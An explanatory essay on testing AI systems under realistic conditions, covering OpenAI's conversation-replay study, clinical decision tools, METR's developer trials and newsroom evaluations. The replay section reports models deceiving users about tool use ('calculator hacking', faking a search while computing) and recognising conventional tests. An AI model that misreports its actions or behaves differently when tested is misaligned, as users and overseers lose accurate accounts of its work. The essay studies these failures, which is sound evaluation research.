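*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) examined whether replaying past conversations can predict how a new OpenAI model will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, cut off each sampled conversation after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the release, it checked real conversations with the new model in the same way.

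This test needs no reference answer, and the requests come from people who wanted something done rather than from a tester who knew the solution. When the rate of a fault rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replay had correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. For banned content alone, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

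Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replay came closer than a forecast of "no change from the previous model" on only 11 of the 20 faults, and it was no better on average. It did come closer on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates had changed substantially. The researchers finalized these forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they used a method that had been improved after GPT-5.4's release.

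The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removed differences between old and new users' requests. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

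Replays also largely avoid the problem of models recognising a test. When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools can change the systems they act on. If an unreleased model could send real messages or delete real files, the test might cause the damage it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A third model, asked to pick the real session out of each pair, chose the simulated one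 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these resources, the figure was only 11.6%.

The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so it may miss much professional work. It came from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, so a new model could have trained on some of them. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

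### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

In a *silent run*, which hospitals also call a silent trial or shadow mode, the model works on live cases but staff don't see its output. *AI as an intervention* recommends this step before a trial because it shows how a model performs on real patients without affecting their care. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, the terms and the reporting vary widely, and there is no formal guidance.

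A model can do well in a silent run by using data that reflect what the staff already suspect. This matters for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients do better with early treatment, so an alarm is useful only if it comes before doctors have noticed the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates each patient's risk score every 20 minutes and is part of a records system that many American hospitals use.

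The researchers analysed 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They measured accuracy as the chance that a patient with sepsis had a higher maximum score than a patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. They also calculated how many cases the hospital's alarm threshold would have caught.

| Scores counted | Accuracy | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
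|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row counts alarms that came after the patient already had sepsis. The second addresses this, but in 85% of sepsis cases doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture. The order enters the record, the score rises, and the patient meets the criteria 46 minutes later. This would count as a successful prediction, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. The model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs.

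Early records also contain less information of every kind, so Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders for comparison. Its accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cutoff from when patients met the criteria to the first sign of treatment. The Epic model's accuracy fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it depended more on what doctors did.

The last row may somewhat understate the model's performance. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while a typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and could collect far more scores. Because the test used each patient's highest score, longer stays gave more chances of a high one, which could help to explain a result below 0.5. Still, only 5% of the early flags were right, about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis.

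According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that several organisations had studied the same model in other workflows and reported benefits for patients. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a two-year prospective evaluation of a different alarm, TREWS, in five hospitals. Such evaluations are uncommon. A later review, *Transforming sepsis management*, cites findings that prospective trials support fewer than 10% of the AI devices approved by the FDA, the American regulator.

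### From teaching cases to emergency records

The same question of timing applies to language models that read patient records. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models on published teaching cases and on records from an emergency department.

The teaching cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and were written after the diagnosis was known. The model, o1-preview, listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases. It scored 79.8% on cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out that the earlier score was inflated by 20 points.

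The study also used six cases that had never been made public. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for doctors using their usual reference sources. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and six cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

For the emergency test, the researchers drew patients at random from a Boston hospital. The final results cover 76 of them. The o1 model and two physicians read the same text from three points in each patient's stay and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and could hardly ever tell. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

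| Point in the stay | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, after a nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

These records are much closer to ordinary work than the teaching cases, but they are still finished work. An earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), reports that the records already included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis at arrival, and the doctors' own assessments and plans by admission. Everyone taking the test could therefore use these judgments, which may be one reason the first physician nearly caught up with o1 at admission. The result at arrival is better evidence about diagnosis from limited information.

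The sample also included only admitted patients, so a model that suspects serious illness too often would look better on it than on everyone who comes in. The lists could contain up to five diagnoses, and the main measure did not account for the harm from wrong ones. Brodeur told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which may do more harm than good.

The graders had established the final diagnosis themselves from the full record, including follow-up visits. Hindsight could have affected what they accepted as "very close", but it should not have favoured the model, since they didn't know whose list they were reading. o1's answers did not change any patient's treatment, and Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials to find out what happens when a model's answers do.

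### Introducing a tool in stages

If a clinic gives every doctor a new tool in March and compares March with February, other changes between the two months may affect the results. Mayo Clinic Platform describes a sepsis algorithm whose predictions got worse because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients. A staged introduction reduces this problem by giving the tool to some teams first and comparing them with the others over the same weeks. If the organisers choose the first teams at random, the staged introduction is also a randomised experiment.

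An alternating introduction switches the tool on and off for the same staff, for example every other week. This compares the same people's work with and without the tool, but it works badly if they remember what the tool taught them.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced a tool called AI Consult in stages in early 2025. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes as they typed. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow one offered advice, and a red one opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. A random half of the clinicians in each clinic got the tool. For the rest, it ran silently, so Penda knew which warnings they would have seen.

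The silent run showed that, in the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's warnings left serious ones unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not. Penda reviewed the warnings and found them generally sound, so better advice alone would not have helped. Managers began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against their colleagues, and unresolved warnings became less common.

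The timing of the advice mattered here too, and live use exposed two problems with it that a replay of old notes would not have revealed. In an early version, the model checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. Penda changed the tool to respond as soon as the clinician finished a section of the notes. Responses then became too slow when many clinicians used the tool at once, so engineers reworked the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

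To measure the effect on care, 108 physicians graded notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with the tool, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

These percentages reflect the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, so a clinic that only installs the software may gain less. The graders also saw only the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more can make a visit look better without changing the patient's care. The largest improvement was a 32% reduction in history-taking errors. When Penda called patients after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not significant. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

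Over the study, the share of visits in the AI group that triggered an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35%. Clinicians had apparently learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered the warnings. In an alternating design, they would have carried that knowledge into the weeks without the tool, making the tool look less useful than it was.

### A randomised trial in the same clinics

Four days after that study ended, a trial of AI Consult began enrolling patients at Penda's clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, rather than the quality of the notes.

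Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% in the other group (94 of 4,654). After adjustment, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

The two figures can disagree because the researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients. At one clinic, the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the other group 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. A raw comparison of patients is therefore partly a comparison of clinics, and the adjusted analysis is meant to remove that effect. Although the trial included thousands of patients, randomising only 103 clinicians limited how evenly it could balance the two groups.

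Treatment failure was also too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. Even if every patient were independent of the others, a trial with groups of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to about 1.3%. If failures fell by 16%, as diagnostic errors had in the earlier study, a trial would need around 55,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting the change. Agweyu and colleagues say that rarer events such as hospitalisation would require more than 100,000.

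Experts again judged the notes to be better with the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high. But there was no clear improvement in particular treatments, such as antibiotics for patients with a fever. Better notes may improve health too slowly or too rarely for a 14-day trial to detect, or they may make little difference to it.

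The trial could also have underestimated the tool. Clinicians in the same building could share what they had learned, and some in the comparison group may have used the tool in the earlier study. Clinicians who had the tool also often ignored some or all of its advice. In a review of 1,000 red warnings, experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. Clinicians' reactions limit how much even good advice can achieve, and a test of the model alone doesn't measure those reactions. Many experiments with programmers also miss how people react to a tool during their real work, because they use set exercises instead.

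### Cancers that appear between screenings

Testers can use archived mammograms to check whether software marks known cancers. But if the software marks a scan that radiologists had passed as clear, the tester may never learn whether the mark was right, because nobody examined the woman further at the time. In a live trial, radiologists can follow up on such a mark to find out whether it is right.

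The Swedish trial MASAI tested AI during live breast screening of 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which software assigned each scan to one or two readers and helped them spot cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

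These percentages depend on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result, before the next screening or within two years, so nobody can count them on the day of the screening. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial showed that AI was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

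With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The detection percentages then imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The software helped find about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared after screening, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11.

Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate doesn't prove that women lived longer or needed less treatment. The researchers could see how small the difference in interval cancers was only because they followed both groups after screening.

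### Consent, delay and harm

Live tests affect people, so organisers usually need their permission, and asking for it changes who takes part. In the Penda trial, research assistants obtained written consent before each consultation. They had to leave out patients who couldn't consent or needed emergency care, so the results don't cover the people for whom a mistake could be most dangerous. The earlier Penda study relied on the clinics' general consent form, which patients had accepted for 78% of eligible visits.

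Withholding a tool also raises an ethical problem. During a silent run, the model may correctly warn of a danger, but the staff who could act never see the warning. Organisers can decide in advance to show staff urgent warnings, but those cases then no longer show what would have happened without the tool. Trials of AI tend to avoid the most dangerous uses. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* classed only three of 114 trials as high risk.

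Trials that wait for patient outcomes produce results that are old by the time they appear. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, women joined MASAI between April 2021 and December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared only in January 2026. The Penda trial finished enrolling in July 2025, and its results appeared about a year later. It tested GPT-4o, and by then OpenAI had released several newer models. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment, not a fixed measure of what such tools can do.

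Clinicians at Penda made every final decision, so they had a chance to catch bad advice. Experts judged 4% of the reviewed warnings to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and an independent review linked none of them to the tool. An agent that can act without approval lacks this safeguard and can affect people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, a UK AI Security Institute test with open internet access reached a real software project.

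## Live studies of programmers and their biases

Programmers' tools record every change to the code, so researchers can follow real work without waiting for outcomes as they would in a medical study. But programmers know whether they are using AI, and in many studies they choose the tasks and report the results themselves. This introduces biases that don't affect a benchmark of old bugs.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

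In early 2025, METR, which later ran the study of maintainers' reviews, tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster at their own work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

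Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise because AI writes longer code or because people split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before random assignment and measuring how long it took, including time spent on changes requested in review.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Allowing AI increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes therefore took about 119. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and METR used the developers' forecasts to correct for that.)

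Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They were decent at estimating in general, since their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it). Outside experts were further off about the effect of AI, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

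Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their projects so well that help was worth less.
- The projects were large, at 1.1 million lines of code on average.
- The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

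These explanations rest on small subsets of the data, so they are only suggestive.

Becker and colleagues measured the slowdown in programmers using early-2025 tools on unusually large and familiar projects. They warned at the time that it might not hold for newer models or in less familiar code.

### Asking people how much AI helped

Hindsight can also affect studies that ask developers afterwards how much AI helped. To answer, developers must estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, when they have already seen the solution. Hindsight bias should make the solution look easier to find than it was, so they would underestimate the time AI saved. METR's developers overestimated it, so something else must have outweighed any such bias. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have assumed that it was also faster.

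Workers' estimates of how much AI helps them also depend on whether they are asked about speed or about the value of the work produced. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about both in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard much faster than usual even though the project hardly needs one.

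Seven respondents estimated a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

Developers' satisfaction with a tool is also a poor measure of the time it saves. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. It reports that 86% were satisfied, although about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Conversely, a review of the research, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), finds that studies mostly report gains in speed or output while developers' opinions of the tools are often negative.

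The best remedy for unreliable self-reports is to measure the work itself under random assignment. The 2025 trial took about 490 hours of developers' time, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour, and its confidence interval was still 37 points wide. Surveys cost less per person, but METR still spent some $49,000 paying about 70% of its respondents an average of $200 each.

### Developers who refused to work without AI

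METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out zero effect.

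METR considers even these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

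The first trial had the same problem to some extent. One participant held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, according to their LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that developers never submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 4% of the time on eight of them and 60% on the other two:

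| Tasks | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 800 | 768 | 4% |
| Two tasks that suit AI | 200 | 80 | 60% |
| All ten | 1,000 | 848 | 15% |

If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 4%, although AI would save 15% across all ten. Adding more developers who choose their tasks this way would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

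In general, if the missing tasks make up a share *w* of the work, and AI saves a share *s*₁ of the time on submitted tasks and *s*₂ on missing ones, then

hidden benefit = *w*(*s*₂ − *s*₁)

Here that is 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.04), or about 11 percentage points. Missing developers have the same effect. If one developer in five stays out of the trial because AI halves their working time, and the other four are like the one in the table, the average saving for all five is about 22%.

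Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) found that some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones are shorter, which makes AI look slower by comparison. Developers who did other things while AI agents ran also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

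METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low but cannot say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to 20% by assuming large gains for the missing tasks and developers. The paper uses assumptions that favour AI to explore how large the bias could be, and does not present 20% as a best guess.

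One of several design changes METR listed is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either with AI or without it throughout. Developers then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them may refuse to join, and differences between them add noise. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company trials of this kind, with 4,867 developers in total. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, but the standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%.

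METR tried a different remedy in November 2026. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned each person either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Since every participant gets an AI model and the same task, they have little reason to drop out and no tasks to hold back. However, the pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also doesn't study participants' real work, because METR chose the task and they would not otherwise have done it.

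### Star ratings for a coding agent

A company can avoid asking anyone to work without AI by giving users different versions of a tool and asking for their opinions. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* Their study used a method called PULSE and covered about 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. Each new conversation used a randomly chosen version of the agent. Whenever the agent finished a command and stopped, the user could rate its work from one to five stars.

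Users rated only about 5% of sessions, 1,747 in all, with an average of 4.07 stars. To make use of the rest, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict ratings from 15 features of a session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent uploaded its code to the project. They then estimated satisfaction with each version as

average rating + *λ* × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

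The method sets *λ* from the data, using a smaller value when the predictions are poor. Suppose the average prediction is 3.9 stars for unrated sessions and 4.1 for rated ones, and *λ* is 0.5. The method then lowers an average rating of 4.07 to 3.97.

This correction assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, but users choose whether to rate. Those who did sent noticeably more messages, though the other features differed little. If users who don't rate are less satisfied than raters whose sessions look the same, the correction will not account for the difference. Paying a random sample of users to rate every session would be better, but it would add expense and interrupt their work.

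Chen and colleagues report that the predictions narrowed their confidence intervals by almost 40%, as much as collecting 2.7 times as many ratings would. This is hard to reconcile with how weak the predictions were. With plenty of unrated sessions, the narrowest possible interval is √(1 − *r*²) times the original width, where *r* is the correlation between predictions and ratings. The best predictor had a correlation of 0.29, which allows a reduction of only about 4%. A 40% reduction needs a correlation of about 0.8. The predictor may have fitted the sessions in these comparisons much better than it would fit new ones, for example because it had trained on some of them. If so, the published intervals are too narrow.

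With that reservation, satisfaction was 5.9% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by 3.1%. The comparison of the two Claude models was inconclusive when based on human ratings alone, with an interval from −4% to 12%.

The researchers compared these ratings with results on seven benchmarks for similar types of task. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven task types. The ratings and benchmarks differed most on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19 points on the benchmark but users rated it 18% lower. GPT-5 was well ahead on both measures for repairing automated build-and-test systems.

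Chen and colleagues describe the overall correlation between the two measures for this pair of models as weakly negative, but the differences they list for the seven types give a weakly positive one, about 0.3. Seven pairs are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero, and some of the ratings come from as few as 35 sessions. The study is good evidence that user ratings and benchmark scores can disagree, but not that a higher benchmark score predicts lower satisfaction.

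### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records cover every developer, including those who would never join a trial or rate a session. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that developers should use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

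Developers chose when to start using AI, and those who started early were already far more productive, so simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. The researchers instead used difference-in-differences, which takes each adopter's change in output and subtracts the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. This works if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Estimates of the average effect ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the method, and two of the more cautious ones were not statistically significant.

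The novelty of a tool can bias a study in either direction. People may try harder with a new tool for a few weeks, or they may be slow until they learn to use it. At this company, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and roughly doubled after nine months. A one-month study would have missed most of the increase.

Longer studies give programmers more practice with AI, but the models also change during the study. He and colleagues used records covering 28 months, in which Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. To see whether they could isolate the effect of each release, they also tested a fake release in August 2025, when none of these models came out. The fake release appeared to raise output by as much as the real ones, so they couldn't tell how much of the growth came from practice and how much from better models.

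Randomly assigning model versions, as PULSE did, solves that problem. But PULSE's comparisons lasted only two or three weeks each, which is too short to show what people learn over nine months. A company could keep a random group on the old model for most of a year and measure both effects, but that group would be stuck with an outdated tool.

The number of pull requests was also the company's official target, so developers had a reason to raise it without doing more work. He and his colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests.

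However, the target didn't measure the extra work for reviewers. The load per reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

### From code to software that people use

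A large increase in pull requests need not produce much more finished software, because pull requests are an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year would have included many people who used AI privately.

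The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

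Counting only commits would show a gain of 180%, while counting releases would show 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps across four marketplaces had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to human work, such as review, that AI does not speed up as much. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If *X* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort, both start at 1 and the two have equal weight (a simplifying assumption), then

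output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 companies. After these companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

Later measures such as these also help with another bias: users in live studies often judge AI's work before its consequences appear. A PULSE user gives five stars when the agent stops, perhaps weeks before a customer runs into a bug. The best remedy is to decide in advance to measure a later outcome, such as whether the code is still in use after three months and whether anyone had to repair it.

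Waiting delays the results and makes it harder to trace an outcome to the AI's work, because other people change the code in the meantime. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold. The researchers had no bug tracker records, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

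## Evaluations built for one organisation's own work

A newsroom that has to choose a model this month can't run a trial with hundreds of people, but it can build a small test from its own work. This is worth doing even when a public test free of contamination and hindsight exists, because the public test may still reward qualities the newsroom doesn't need.

### The same answer in two workplaces

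Suppose a newspaper's archive holds 100 documents relevant to a story. Search system A returns 495 documents, 95 of them relevant. System B returns 65, 60 of them relevant. Search benchmarks often use the F1 score, which is twice the number of relevant documents returned, divided by the sum of the number of documents returned and the number of relevant documents in the archive. A scores 190/595, or 0.32, and B scores 120/165, or 0.73. A reporter with an hour to find some background will agree with that ranking. An investigative reporter who would rather read 400 useless documents than miss one incriminating letter will prefer A, because it misses 5 of the relevant documents and B misses 40.

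Journalists in the workshop study by Li and colleagues drew similar distinctions. Length and appeal matter in a summary for readers, while bias and the attribution of sources matter more in one that a reporter will use as a working note. A factual story needs accuracy above all, while a narrative one also needs tension. Summary styles also differ from one journalist to the next.

A new model can be better than older ones at one task and worse at another that sounds similar. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was slightly better than before at establishing when, where and by whom a photograph was taken. The investigative group Bellingcat found it much worse than OpenAI's older o4-mini-high at working out a photograph's location. A newsroom that relied on a general score for "visual reasoning" could have chosen the wrong model for either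 job.

### What 23 journalists wanted from a test

The one-day workshop took place in the United States in the summer of 2025. Its 23 participants had used or built AI tools for news, and they rated beforehand how important it was to test various tasks and values. From these ratings and earlier research, Li and colleagues chose six uses of AI and six values for discussion. The uses were extracting information from documents, searching by meaning, summarising, converting material between formats, background research and fact-checking. The values were accuracy, transparency, confidence or uncertainty, accountability, objectivity and timeliness. Small groups then discussed how to test a model on each.

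The values were hard to turn into scores. Some participants would accept less accuracy in an internal tool than in one that readers use. Values also conflicted. Publishing quickly leaves less time for checks, and a newsroom that admits its doubts competes with others that make bolder statements. Combining such values into one score requires deciding how much of one to trade for another, and two newsrooms may decide differently.

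Participants also disagreed about test material. Some distrusted published stories because technology companies might train their models on them and then do well on the test. They preferred internal data, which also matched their own work more closely. Others objected that outsiders can't check a test built on internal data. They had doubts about public data too, including the ethics of using other people's work and how quickly the data goes out of date.

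When the researchers asked participants for internal data, some organisations were willing to share it for research, but for confidentiality reasons none agreed to release it for a public benchmark.

Another obstacle, participants said, was that their organisations lacked the time and staff to build good datasets. In CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism*, people needed three to four hours to write each long summary that served as a human standard, so 30 of them would take 90 to 120 hours before anyone graded a model. Participants also asked who counts as an expert, since editors, lawyers and readers may judge a summary differently.

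Some participants wanted one standard benchmark for journalism, while others preferred a "cookbook" that each newsroom could adapt. Li and colleagues built a prototype cookbook of three notebooks, which combine explanations with code that a journalist can run. Each notebook uses a published investigation to test how well a model extracts information that reporters had already recorded and checked. One also tests how a model handles uncertainty, using entries that a reporter had marked "unsure".

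The notebooks still test models only on finished stories. Two of the three stories date from 2019 and 2020, so a current model may have trained on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only after publication, whereas participants wanted to test models during reporting. The workshop also can't show how common these views are, because the researchers invited people with AI experience. Five of the 23 participants worked in universities and only one worked for a local outlet.

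### Building a test from new assignments

A newsroom can avoid many of the errors of post-hoc tests by adding assignments to its test before the reporting begins. For example, if an editor asks a reporter on 1 March to look through 400 city contracts, the editor can add the assignment to the test that day, in exactly the words the reporter received. Nobody yet knows whether there is a story, so the wording can't reveal the finding, and the editor can't choose the case because the reporting succeeded. To stop enthusiastic staff from picking tasks that suit AI, the newsroom can add every fifth assignment.

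The newsroom then saves everything the reporter has at the start, including all 400 contracts. This keeps later information out of the test and stops a tester from cutting the pile to the 12 contracts that proved relevant. The web is harder to save, so the newsroom should run today's models straight away and store their answers, which makes the test prospective for those models. A model released in October can only work from the saved files, without web access, and its training data may already include the story.

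The editor writes the grading criteria before the reporter finds anything, which helps keep the published version from becoming the answer key. The criteria might require the model to cite the page behind each suspicion and to say when the files don't settle a question. CJR recommends "fail tests" that reflect a newsroom's priorities, so the editor could also decide that one invented quotation fails an answer, however good the rest is.

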